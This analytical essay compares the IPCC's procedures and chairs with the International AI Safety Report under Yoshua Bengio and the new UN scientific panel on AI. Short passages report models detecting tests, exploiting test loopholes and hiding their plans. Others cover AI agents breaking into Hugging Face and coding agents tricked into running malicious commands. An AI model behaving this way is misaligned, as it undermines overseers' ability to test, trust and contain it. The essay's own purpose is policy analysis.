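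The Advisory Body's defenders can argue that only a broad body could have won over the General Assembly. Its members counted seven AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the Bletchley summit, and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Many of those 118 would have seen a small group of famous researchers, mostly from North America and Europe, as another initiative that left them out. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) calls the Assembly's resolution a timely and substantive step when consensus is elusive.

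The reply is good but overstated. The Assembly's two AI resolutions of 2024 also passed by consensus, and governments, not expert bodies, sponsored both. Oweke's account suggests that the 2025 resolution passed without a vote partly because it was vague. The Advisory Body's breadth probably made its proposals easier to accept, especially for developing countries, but there is no good evidence that it was necessary.

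The body's breadth was also more useful for some of its work than for the rest. How the UN should choose experts or share the benefits of AI is largely a political question, on which eight computer scientists have no special authority. Whether people could lose control of AI is much more a scientific question, and the members' compromise on it gave governments little information about the strength of the evidence. Morse and colleagues would have accepted more political control even over the panel's scientific findings. They proposed that a council of 40 governments should be able to amend the panel's annual report by a two-thirds majority, because they expected governments to take a report more seriously if they had approved it.

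## Climate scientists and the leadership of the IPCC as a model

Two UN bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess climate research for governments, which approve the summaries of its reports sentence by sentence. Climate scientists have therefore had more than thirty years to observe whether governments take a report more seriously once they have approved it. People who want an international scientific body for AI usually cite the IPCC as a model. Its chairs have been prominent experts with considerable influence over how the organisation runs, but little over what its summaries say.

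### Who does what

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Scientists do this in three working groups, on the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it. The procedures of the IPCC (2013) split each stage between scientists and governments.

| Stage | Scientists | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Draft it at a scoping meeting | Agree the scope, outline, schedule and budget |
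| Authors | The elected bureau of each working group selects them | Nominate candidates, as observer organisations also do |
| Drafts | Write them and identify well-supported rival views | No formal role |
| Review | Comment on both drafts | Comment on the second draft |
| Chapters | Remain responsible for the content | Accept them as a whole |
| Summary | Draft it and advise on changes | Approve it line by line |

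Each working group's report is more than 1,000 pages long. By accepting it, governments agree only that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced. The summary is about 30 pages long and is the part that ministers and negotiators use. In line-by-line approval, governments and scientists agree on every sentence of the summary, usually at a meeting of about five days.

Under the IPCC's written rule, the leading authors "should be consulted" to keep the summary consistent with the chapters. This is weaker than the veto they are often said to have over changes that contradict the evidence, but in practice they have more power than the rule gives them. *The Politics of Approval*, a study based on interviews and observation, describes how each passage's authors sit on the podium beside the chair and say whether a proposed wording fits their chapter. In 1995 Saudi Arabia's chief delegate, Mohammad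 Al Sabban, kept objecting to text that other delegates had already worked out with the authors. When the lead author Ben Santer lost his temper, Al Sabban told him his job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Saudi Arabia eventually withdrew its objection to the sentence because the alternative was a footnote naming it as the only country to dissent.

The authors have much less power to prevent deletions. In 2014 they grouped countries by income to show where emissions came from. Some developing countries feared that negotiators would use these groups in talks on a new climate agreement. After three days without a compromise, governments cut four figures and all the related paragraphs from the summary. The authors published the figures in the journal *Science*, where other scientists learned about them, but this did not make governments treat them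 as agreed.

EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* argues that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened a later summary, which delegates from 195 nations spent a week reviewing. Such cases attract the most attention, but *The Politics of Approval* finds that most interventions only swap words or reorder sentences, and some make the text clearer. Only about 30 countries are very active in the process.

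Governments can still disown reports they have approved. In December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, two months after governments had approved its summary. But negotiators do use the reports. At the 2007 Bali climate conference, they argued over an IPCC proposal for sharing emission cuts between rich and poor countries, though they did not adopt it. Approval seems to bring a report into negotiations without determining what governments decide.

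### "Policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive"

The IPCC's principles (2013) require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", although the reports may cover facts that bear on particular policies. The IPCC (2010) described its goal as providing information that is "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its reports can therefore include conditional statements. For example, the report on 1.5°C sets out how fast emissions would have to fall to keep warming within that limit, without recommending that governments do so.

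The rule is harder to apply when a finding obviously favours one side. In 1995 a draft put a higher monetary value on a life in rich countries than on one in poor countries. This could be defended as a standard economic calculation, but developing countries could not accept it, and the IPCC needed an extra session to finish the summary. The country groups of 2014 caused similar trouble. In both cases, the governments that had to decide whether a claim was neutral had an interest in the answer.

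The rule applies to reports and gives little guidance on what a chair may say in an interview. According to a paper by the IPCC (2026), the chair still has no formal terms of reference. A chair's neutrality therefore depends largely on custom and personal judgement.

### Bert Bolin and the first report

Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist, chaired the IPCC from 1988 to 1997. He had helped organise climate research for decades, and he used his standing to bring together scientists and governments that had little experience working with each other. They produced the first assessment in less than two years, in time for the negotiations that led to the UN climate convention of 1992.

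Bolin had far less control over the text. He drafted a synthesis of the three working groups' findings and put it to governments in 1990. The American delegation wanted more emphasis on uncertainty, the Soviet delegation wanted to include the possible benefits for farming, and some developing countries refused to join a consensus document. The meeting ended a day late, at four in the morning, with most of the delegates on the podium shouting at each other. The delegates abandoned Bolin's draft and combined long extracts from the physical science summary with some of the less contentious conclusions from the other two working groups.

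That choice of extracts suggests that scientific authority works best when the scientists share methods and the subject is less political. The physical scientists had shared methods, and observers described the approval of their summary as fairly collegial. The other two groups had much more trouble. They mixed several disciplines and professions without common methods, and their subjects were more political.

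### Robert Watson loses the chair

Robert Watson, a British atmospheric scientist who had worked in the Clinton administration, succeeded Bolin. Down To Earth's *Taking over* (1996) reports that his election that year annoyed India, which boycotted the meeting because there was only one candidate.

Early in 2001 the oil company ExxonMobil sent the new Bush administration a memo asking whether the United States could have Watson replaced. According to Lewis (2002), the memo alluded to his "personal agenda" on climate change. The United States did not renominate him and announced its support for Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian energy economist, in *U.S. Announces Nomination of Dr. Susan Solomon as Co-Chair* (U.S. Department of State, 2002).

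This was the first contested election for the post. The IPCC's deputy secretary said there was no clear procedure for nominations (Giles, 2002), and the IPCC did not adopt full election procedures until 2006. The official record (IPCC, 2003) lists three nominees and describes a secret ballot to be decided by a simple majority. Pachauri beat Watson by 76 votes to 49.

ExxonMobil's lobbying explains why the United States dropped Watson better than it explains why he lost, because the United States had only one vote. India had nominated Pachauri in September 2001, so there would probably have been a contest anyway. Dickson attributes the result partly to developing countries that wanted one of their own specialists in charge. NRDC, an environmental group, claims in its statement *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* (2002) that industry lobbyists also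 worked with oil-exporting countries in Geneva. Both could be true. Watson would have won if 14 of Pachauri's voters had chosen him, so American support or the lobbying might have decided the result, but nobody can check because the ballot was secret.

*Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (Physics Today, 2002) cites delegates who said the United States mainly wanted the IPCC to have less influence in American politics, and expected this if the chair was not an American. They said it also wanted better relations with India and the chance to claim that it was supporting developing countries. Watson's supporters included Europe and nearly all other industrialised countries. Britain tried to arrange a joint chairmanship at the last minute, but the idea did not appeal to India or Pachauri.

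Watson's opponents could argue that he was no longer neutral. Grist, which was sympathetic to him, wrote that the IPCC had begun to advocate climate policy more openly under his leadership. But it also wrote that the energy industry objected to his view that human activity was warming the planet. The IPCC's own 2001 report had reached that conclusion, so a chair who only repeated the report would have drawn the same objection. Governments replaced Watson with Pachauri, who also had opinions on policy. He told Physics Today that the world needed to go "far beyond" the emission cuts in the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time.

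### Rajendra Pachauri and the Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC's 2007 assessment included a claim that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. Glaciers that large could not melt so quickly. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article rather than peer-reviewed research.

The claim was in a regional chapter and not in the summary, so governments had never approved it line by line. But the ordinary review should have caught it. Japan's government had asked how certain the statement was, and an expert reviewer had doubted that it applied to the very large Karakoram glaciers, but the authors left the date in.

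Pachauri had not written the passage, and no chair can check thousands of pages. His bigger failure was calling a paper from India's environment ministry "voodoo science" when it questioned the alarming claims about glaciers. In January 2010, nearly three years after the assessment, the IPCC admitted that the 2035 estimate was poorly substantiated. The error did not affect the main evidence for climate change, but the delay and Pachauri's remark made it much easier for opponents to use.

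Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, then asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August 2010 the council found that the assessment process had worked well overall, but that the IPCC had been slow to respond to errors and needed stronger management. It recommended an executive committee, a conflict-of-interest policy and a limit of one assessment for each chair. Pachauri was already on his second assessment and stayed until 2015, when he resigned for unrelated reasons.

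In response, the IPCC set up an executive committee and a procedure for correcting errors in 2011, and that November it adopted revised procedures in Kampala (IPCC, 2011). The current rules require it to publish drafts, reviewers' comments and authors' replies after a report is finished, so outsiders can see only then whether authors ignored a warning. Line-by-line approval would not have helped much, since diplomats are more likely to notice a sentence that hurts their country than a scientific error such as the claim that a thick glacier could melt by 2035.

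### James Hansen outside the IPCC

On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, James Hansen of NASA told a US Senate committee that he was 99% confident the world was getting warmer and highly confident that greenhouse gases were the cause. His testimony made front pages and probably did more than any scientific report to bring global warming to the American public's attention. The IPCC first met that November, but officials had been planning it since the year before, so the testimony did not lead to its creation.

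Many climate scientists agreed that warming was likely but thought Hansen had gone beyond the evidence in saying it was already detectable. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC said that clear detection of the human effect was unlikely for a decade or more. In 1995 it found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. Hansen could say roughly this seven years earlier because he did not first have to persuade other authors or a Saudi delegate.

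Hansen turned out to be right, but an equally confident scientist who was wrong could have testified just as quickly. In 1988, senators had no good way to tell the two apart. By 1995, they could at least see that a large group of researchers had examined the claim and that governments, including reluctant ones, had accepted it.

Gottstein and Matz (2007) argue in *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice* that advisers should act much like honest brokers, but that scientific institutions also have a duty to speak up, unasked, when the authorities miss signs of danger. Hansen could give such warnings without drawing the IPCC's assessment into the argument, because he did not chair the panel. Watson and Pachauri also gave some warnings while chairing it, as Yoshua Bengio now does as chair of the International AI Safety Report.

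### How well the comparison fits AI

AI researchers disagree much more than climate scientists do today, but a better comparison is with climate scientists in 1988, when the IPCC was founded. They had not yet agreed that people were already warming the planet, and the IPCC helped to record the evidence as it accumulated. But they shared an understanding of the physics and had temperature records they could use to find out who was right. Some AI research is similar, such as measuring whether a model can find flaws in software. Researchers have no such records for loss of control, so on that subject an AI panel would be more like the IPCC's mixed groups in 1990 than its group of physical scientists.

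Speed is a more serious problem. The IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years, usually five to seven years apart. At that pace, an AI panel that agreed its outline in 2019 would have reported around 2025, following an outline three years older than ChatGPT. The outline is as much of an obstacle as the wait, because governments agree it at the start. But the IPCC's minimum review periods add up to only about 22 weeks: six for experts, eight for experts and governments, and eight for governments to comment on the final summary. The rest of the time goes mostly to planning, writing and waiting for new research. An AI body could keep the reviews and still report every year if it covered less.

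AI companies hold much of the evidence about their unreleased models, their internal tests and how people use their products, and faster procedures cannot fix that. Climate science did not have the same problem, because although oil companies studied global warming decades ago, universities and public agencies could measure the same atmosphere. A panel on AI that relies on published research will miss some of the companies' evidence, and if it relies on company disclosures, it has to trust the companies. Inviting company staff to help would bring the panel closer to the evidence, but it could also let them influence the text. At the IPCC's first approval meetings, industry lobbyists could suggest wording, until a working group co-chair asked observers to leave the discussion to governments.

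Far fewer states control the outcome in AI than in climate change. Every country produces emissions, so a climate agreement eventually needs nearly all of them. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and an agreement between those two countries would cover most of the leading systems. A summary approved by almost 200 governments, like the IPCC's, is therefore less necessary for controlling AI development. But the results would still affect the other governments, which have few other ways to get an assessment that neither the United States nor China wrote.

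### An IPCC for AI?

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an intergovernmental Commission on Frontier AI modelled on the IPCC. Bengio was one of the paper's 11 authors, along with researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The commission would establish a scientific position on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI and on how to manage them. It would also give governments a common source of expertise, especially useful to those with little of their own. The main difficulties, according to Ho and colleagues, were that there was little research on advanced AI to assess and that governments would try to politicise the work.

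Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, wants to copy a different part of the IPCC. He thinks the International AI Safety Report does a good job of collecting evidence, but that nobody is forming a scientific consensus about that evidence. He would give that job to NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He rejects the AI summits as too political. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, spoke of threats to humanity at the 2023 summit, he notes, while her successor, J.D. Vance, said in 2025 that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

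Bommasani does not expect researchers to agree on everything. He would have them state their uncertainty in standard terms and record where they differ, as the IPCC does. This would be useful, and it answers the objection that a divided field cannot have a panel. But NeurIPS has no member governments, and it depends heavily on money from the AI industry, a conflict of interest that he thinks it can manage. A conference might well find out what AI researchers believe, but it could not get ministries to spend a week debating the findings, which is the main thing that distinguishes the IPCC from a large literature review.

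Skeptics of the model can cite the same week of arguing. If governments had to approve an AI summary line by line, they would be most likely to cut the passages on loss of control, given what the United States told the Security Council in 2025. They cut the country groups in the same way in 2014. Defenders can reply that IPCC rules let a government have its dissent recorded, and that Saudi Arabia gave way in 1995 to avoid being the only government named. But that threat works on a government that would be embarrassed to stand alone, and the United States voted against the UN Panel with only Paraguay joining it.

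Ho and colleagues mention another precedent, the scientific panel that assesses damage to the ozone layer. Its scientists write their reports without line-by-line approval from governments, which have still used the reports to tighten the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that phases out the chemicals responsible. As with AI, production was concentrated in a few companies in a few countries. But those companies could develop and sell substitutes for the chemicals, which made it much easier for them to accept the science.

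## Chairing the International AI Safety Report

The chair of the International AI Safety Report makes the final decisions on it, and governments do not approve it line by line. Britain gave the chair this role in the guiding principles it published in February 2024, although it said that bodies such as the IPCC had inspired those principles. Yoshua Bengio has been chair from the start, while campaigning on some of the dangers that the Report assesses.

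### How an edition is made

The governments at Bletchley Park agreed to support the Report in November 2023, and Britain has hosted its secretariat since then. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nine secretariat staff at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. The British Crown owns the Report's copyright.

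Under the UK government's 2024 rules, the secretariat collects comments from the government-nominated advisory panel, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the chair on making the text useful to policymakers. It has no decision-making power, but British officials handle every other government's comments, so they see more of the drafting than anyone else outside the writing team.

Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, within weeks of the previous edition's release. The team used evidence published before December 2025 and released the Report on 3 February 2026.

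The 2026 edition names 34 writers, including Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads. None of them lists a large AI developer as an employer. Several work for organisations concerned mainly with the risks of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. But the team also includes Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who is known for arguing that AI is a fairly normal technology, and Rishi Bommasani, who wants an AI research conference to build the consensus that he thinks the Report does not. The "over 100 experts" in the publicity include advisers and panel members as well as writers.

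Outside specialists review early drafts. The writers then produce a consolidated draft, which goes to the advisory panel, the 24 senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Kapoor's frequent co-author Arvind Narayanan. Finally, the writers and the chair consider the comments and use them "where appropriate".

The 18 companies that reviewed the 2026 edition include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but no Chinese companies. China nominated a panel member, and two of the senior advisers work at Tsinghua University, but none of them can tell the writers much about what Chinese developers find in their unreleased models.

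### The chair's powers

The 2024 rules gave the chair "final decision-making authority" over the Report's scope, the choice of writers, and the content, down to the wording of the final version. He also chairs the meetings of the advisory panel, which should meet at least twice for each report. He and the secretariat must try to reach consensus among the panel's members. If they fail, he decides the substance of the dispute, and a member who still disagrees can have the disagreement noted in the Report. The UK government (2025) says that the chair and the panel agreed on these procedures, so the panel's members accepted that he could overrule them.

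These rules covered only the interim report and the first full one. The front matter of the 2026 edition describes the chair's position a little differently. Bengio "has ultimate responsibility" for the Report and oversaw its development from beginning to end, but the writing team he led "jointly had full discretion over its content". The advisory panel provided "technical feedback only". The front matter does not explain what happens if Bengio and his fellow writers disagree, but presumably he would prevail, since he is responsible for the result.

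The Report also includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the other contributors or the governments that supported it. As chair, Bengio is therefore responsible for a text he may not fully agree with.

The chair's power to choose the writers probably matters more than his final say over the wording. A chair who kept overruling thirty colleagues would soon lose some of them, and they might well say why, but one who had picked people with views similar to his own would rarely need to overrule them. The 2024 rules are meant to limit this by requiring experts "across a breadth of views", though the chair judges how much breadth is enough.

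### Disagreement in the interim edition

The interim report came out in May 2024, six months after Bletchley. The rules required its writers to state clearly where experts agreed, and to explain where and why they did not. In his foreword to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), Bengio wrote that experts disagreed about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, especially those of systems that did not exist yet. UK AISI, the British institute that coordinated the work, lists "areas of disagreement" among the report's findings, next to AI progress and risks, in its *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

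The interim report thus described disagreement in the field in its main text. Panel members whom the chair had not satisfied could put their objections in footnotes or an appendix. This approach is more informative than the UN Advisory Body's compromise on extinction.

It also let people who disagreed about catastrophe contribute to the same document. But a minister who reads that experts disagree does not learn how many are on each side or which side has the better argument. The 2026 edition partly addresses this with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios ranging from stagnation to faster progress. However, both cover what AI will be able to do by 2030, not how likely it is to escape control.

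### From the interim report to the 2026 edition

| Published | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Capabilities, risks and areas of disagreement |
| January 2025 | First full report | A wide range of risks, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage |
| October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and what they mean for risk |
| November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
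| February 2026 | Second full report | "Emerging risks" from the most capable systems |

The writers argued that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", so the team added the two Key Updates, according to *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Transformer's interview for the launch of the second full report.

The 2026 edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio writes that the narrower scope followed extensive consultation and was meant to complement the UN Panel, which has a broader remit. This division of labour is sensible, although it also brings the Report closer to the dangers that worry its chair most. The edition still has a section on jobs, and it adds one on human autonomy, which covers how chatbots affect people's critical thinking.

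In Delhi on 20 February 2026, Bengio said he was "committed to continue supporting such reporting", according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Neither he nor the British government seems to have announced a third edition or another Key Update since.

### What changed on loss of control

The first full report recorded wide agreement that existing systems were not capable enough to escape human control, but very little agreement on whether systems would be within the next several years. Bengio and colleagues kept the first finding in the 2026 edition, writing that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously.

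The main change was in the evidence from tests. Models could more often tell when they were being tested, and they more often exploited loopholes in the tests. Experiments had also shown models learning to hide their plans while doing so. A model that behaves better in tests than in use can pass a safety test without being safe, so developers might release it without noticing a dangerous capability.

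This casts some doubt on the reassuring finding about current systems, which presumably rests partly on the same kind of tests. The report said there was still too little evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would lead to a loss of control, and that nobody had worked out in enough detail how that might happen.

Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had combined in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

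Whether the break-in was itself a loss of control depends on the definition. The 2026 Report uses the term for AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". OpenAI contained its agents, so the break-in does not qualify. The UN Panel's definition requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system, which arguably fits what happened for a few days in July. Governments that receive both documents could easily mistake this difference in definition for a change in the danger.

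### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities grow quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work or do harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious risks. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a similar problem in 1980. He argued that a technology is easiest to control when nobody knows what it will do, and that by the time its harms are clear, it has become difficult to change.

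The writers can use the dilemma without breaking the rule against policy recommendations, because it does not imply what a minister should do. But it does change how the choice looks. Suppose an official treats waiting to regulate as the neutral starting point, because nobody has proved AI agents can escape control. Once the official accepts the dilemma, waiting becomes a decision with downsides of its own, and the official has to argue that they are smaller than the downsides of a bad rule.

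The dilemma also strengthens the case for rules that are inexpensive, easy to reverse or likely to produce better evidence, because they do fairly well whether the danger turns out to be large or small. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the forewords to the 2026 edition, highlighted "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to add specific safeguards if tests show that its model has a particular dangerous capability. The company can then wait for evidence before adding the safeguards, but this works only if the tests can be trusted, which the same edition gives reasons to doubt.

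One objection is that people could use the dilemma to justify precautions against almost anything, because evidence is always thin for harms that have not happened yet, including imaginary ones. To decide how much precaution is worthwhile, a government also needs some idea of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and whether anyone could undo it.

Bengio's answer is that if a risk could be catastrophic, policymakers need to pay attention even without proof. In Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), a record of another session in Delhi, he compares AI to climate tipping points, where past evidence is too limited to be sure that one will occur. This is a good argument for spending something on preparation, but it does not show how much to spend, or whether a government should give up large benefits from AI to avoid a risk that nobody can measure.

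The International AI Safety Report does not always treat acting early and acting late evenly. Its section on loss of control says that policymakers "must prepare for a risk whose likelihood, nature, and timing remain uncertain". That is close to a recommendation, although "prepare" could mean anything from commissioning a study to restricting which systems an AI agent may use. The report leaves that choice open and notes that restrictions may reduce AI's benefits.

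The version of this dilemma that reached the UN is less balanced. In July 2026 the UN Panel, which Bengio co-chairs, told governments that they need evidence to govern AI but that by the time it is clear "it may be too late to act on it", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). At least the press release that Xinhua quotes omits the danger of acting too early, which leaves only an argument for acting soon.

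### Which governments backed the Report, and how they used it

The UK government's first full report in January 2025 had an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, including the United States, and by the UN, the EU and the OECD. The 2026 edition names the same three organisations and 29 countries, and the United States is not among them. The 2026 list is introduced with the word "including", so it might be incomplete, but Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) also give the number of nominating countries as 29 in their online summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

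Bengio confirmed that the American government gave feedback on earlier versions of the 2026 edition but declined to sign the final one. It does not seem to have given a reason. It might have objected to the content or simply not wanted to join another international project. Its later vote against the UN Panel makes the second explanation more plausible.

Endorsement means less here than at the IPCC. No government approves the Report's text, which, according to the front matter, does not necessarily represent any government's views. Backing the Report mainly means nominating someone to comment on it. American companies still reviewed the 2026 edition, and many of its writers and senior advisers work at American universities.

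Bengio's final authority as chair probably protected the text from American pressure. At the IPCC, a determined government can get a paragraph on a sensitive subject cut from the summary, whereas here the United States could only argue with Bengio or leave. The Report's findings on loss of control remained, but he could not stop the United States from leaving, and the Report lost the support of the country with the most advanced AI companies.

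Governments have done much to circulate the Report. The UK government says that panel members will promote the Report's findings in their own countries. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources posted the 2025 edition on its website (*International AI safety report 2025*, 2025) and later added the Second Key Update. Ministers from Britain and India wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. In China, the state newspaper China Daily quoted Stephen Clare, one of the lead writers, as saying that policymakers should try to understand a "potentially quite wild situation".

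It is harder to find a government that changed a policy because of the Report. Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, discussed the 2026 edition with Bengio in Delhi and described a law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified. But Singapore had passed the law the year before, and Teo presented it as a response to the misuse of AI, without crediting the Report.

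### Bengio as assessor and campaigner

As chair, Bengio must keep the Report neutral on policy. Elsewhere he argues for international agreements and against building more capable systems that nobody knows how to control. He sometimes makes clear which role he is speaking in. He told Transformer, as an AI researcher and not as chair, that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest". But earlier in the same interview, while discussing the Report, he said that slow progress on managing the risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers", and Transformer used a version of that remark in its headline.

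The contrast was sharper in September 2026. On 21 September the UN Panel, with Bengio as co-chair, published its cautious brief on the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that the leading companies offered "no convincing technical solutions". In February, the Report had described researchers as starting to develop potentially promising ways to address the causes of misalignment. The two statements are compatible, since a promising idea may not yet be a convincing solution, but a diplomat who heard the speech would probably be much more alarmed than one who had only read the Report.

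The Report's publicity also differs from its text. Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents can now "reliably" complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The Office of the Chair's press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), says that systems became able to complete some tasks that would take a person "multiple hours". Both can be true, because agents can sometimes complete longer tasks than they can complete reliably, but the press release gives the more striking figure without the qualification about reliability.

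Bengio's work at LawZero raises a more specific conflict of interest. He founded the non-profit in 2025 and is its scientific director. LawZero is trying to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own, partly to act as a check on AI agents. The 2026 International AI Safety Report describes research into "non-agentic AI systems that are trustworthy by design", which could provide extra oversight of untrusted agents. This is essentially LawZero's programme, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report.

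The passage is short and appears among descriptions of several other approaches, including methods for examining a model's inner workings and monitoring its reasoning. Omitting a known line of research because the chair works on it would have been odd. The Report also lists LawZero among Bengio's affiliations, which partly meets the rule that contributors' interests should be transparent. But readers would have to know what LawZero does to see the connection, and a sentence next to the passage could easily have explained it.

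LawZero is a non-profit, so Bengio does not stand to make money from it as the head of an AI company might. But it needs funding, and donors are more likely to support safer AI if they believe ordinary AI is dangerous. A chair in this position might, perhaps without meaning to, choose writers and wording that make the danger look larger. The 2026 edition offers only limited support for this concern. It says current systems cannot cause a loss of control, and it presents the economists' disagreement about jobs fairly evenly.

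Bengio has answered questions about neutrality in general terms. Asked in Delhi how scientific assessments for governments work in practice, he said they should provide a shared understanding and resist political and business interests "as much as is humanly possible", according to Digital Watch. At the other Delhi session, he said that scientific rigour, humility and group review help keep false claims away from policymakers. This is a reasonable defence of the Report's text, which many people with different views have checked, but a weaker defence of having a campaigner as chair, because the group does not review his speeches and governments may judge the Report by them.

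Bengio also suggested that scientists could add policy options to the Report, with the likely consequences of each, without recommending one. In Roger Pielke's terms, this would make the Report less like a science arbiter and more like an honest broker. But under the 2024 rules, Bengio would make the final decision about which options to include and how to describe their consequences.

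## Leading the UN's scientific panel on AI

Yoshua Bengio has much less power over the UN Panel than over the International AI Safety Report. He co-chairs the Panel with Maria Ressa, its 40 members elected them both, and the General Assembly's resolution gives neither of them final say over a text.

### The mandate under resolution 79/325

Under the resolution, the Panel writes a yearly report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI to inform the Global Dialogue. The report must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The Panel may also publish thematic briefs on emerging issues, but it may not assess military uses. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Guterres said their work would let every country "engage on an equal footing", whatever its technological capacity, as Euronews (2026) reported.

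The military exclusion is awkward because the same AI agent could break into a company's servers or a defence ministry's. The Panel can study attacks on companies, and did so in September, but governments have to look elsewhere for an assessment of what such agents could do in a war.

Oweke notes that the Panel, unlike the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES, has no plenary of governments. Governments therefore cannot cut a paragraph from its reports, as they did from the IPCC's summary in 2014. UN officials cannot either, because the Panel's findings need no UN review or approval, according to its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). But the members also have to write their own rules, and critics have asked to see them.

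Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN's technology office to run the secretariat. They preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies and leave substantive work to the experts. As a compromise, Amandeep Gill, who heads that office, coordinates a secretariat that includes staff from two other agencies and may give "substantive support" if the Panel asks.

### A scientist and a journalist

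Ressa co-founded Rappler, a Philippine news site, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. On 1 July 2026 she and Bengio presented the Panel's first report to journalists. The UN transcript of the briefing was generated automatically, so its wording may be slightly inaccurate.

Ressa did most of the summarising. Her three main points were that AI progress is not slowing, power is concentrating, and nobody can guarantee control. She also spoke from experience about what happens to a country when lies spread faster than facts. Bengio spent more time on uncertainty. He said capabilities might level off within a month, or AI might speed up its own development by doing more of the research. He called himself "agnostic" about which would happen and said governments needed decisions that would work in either case.

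Ressa also described both sides of the evidence dilemma, telling the journalists that policy fails when policymakers wait for evidence and also when they act without it.

Both co-chairs found it difficult to explain the ban on recommendations. The day after the US government let Anthropic restore two models that it had made the company disable, a reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said that avoiding them made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

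Later in the same briefing, however, she said the most urgent shift was from moderating content to changing the design of online platforms. "You regulate the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself," she said. She presented this as a finding of the report, but it sounds very much like a recommendation, and she has campaigned on the subject for a decade. In the press release quoted by Xinhua, she added that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". The executive summary says only that the benefits are not automatic. Both of the Panel's leaders are campaigners, with different causes, although Bengio's advocacy gets more attention.

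Another reporter suggested that the IPCC's decades of describing climate change without making recommendations hadn't worked. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different, and that mixing them distorts the truth. He gave the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as an example. He also said that outside the Panel, he, Ressa and many of their colleagues do argue for policies. The separation he described therefore depends on listeners knowing when a co-chair is no longer speaking for the Panel.

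### The preliminary report

The members wrote the report in about six weeks, using figures up to May. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) organised it into seven domains, and the table pairs each with one finding.

| Domain | Finding |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
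| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for a diabetic eye disease, where a care network already existed to treat them |
| Economy | Employment of young American workers in exposed jobs fell by roughly 15% relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and environment | Attackers could trick widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts |
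| Human rights, information and democracy | False claims from AI models persuaded people as well as true ones did |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | People have turned images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexualised deepfakes |
| Management, governance and reliability | AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models |

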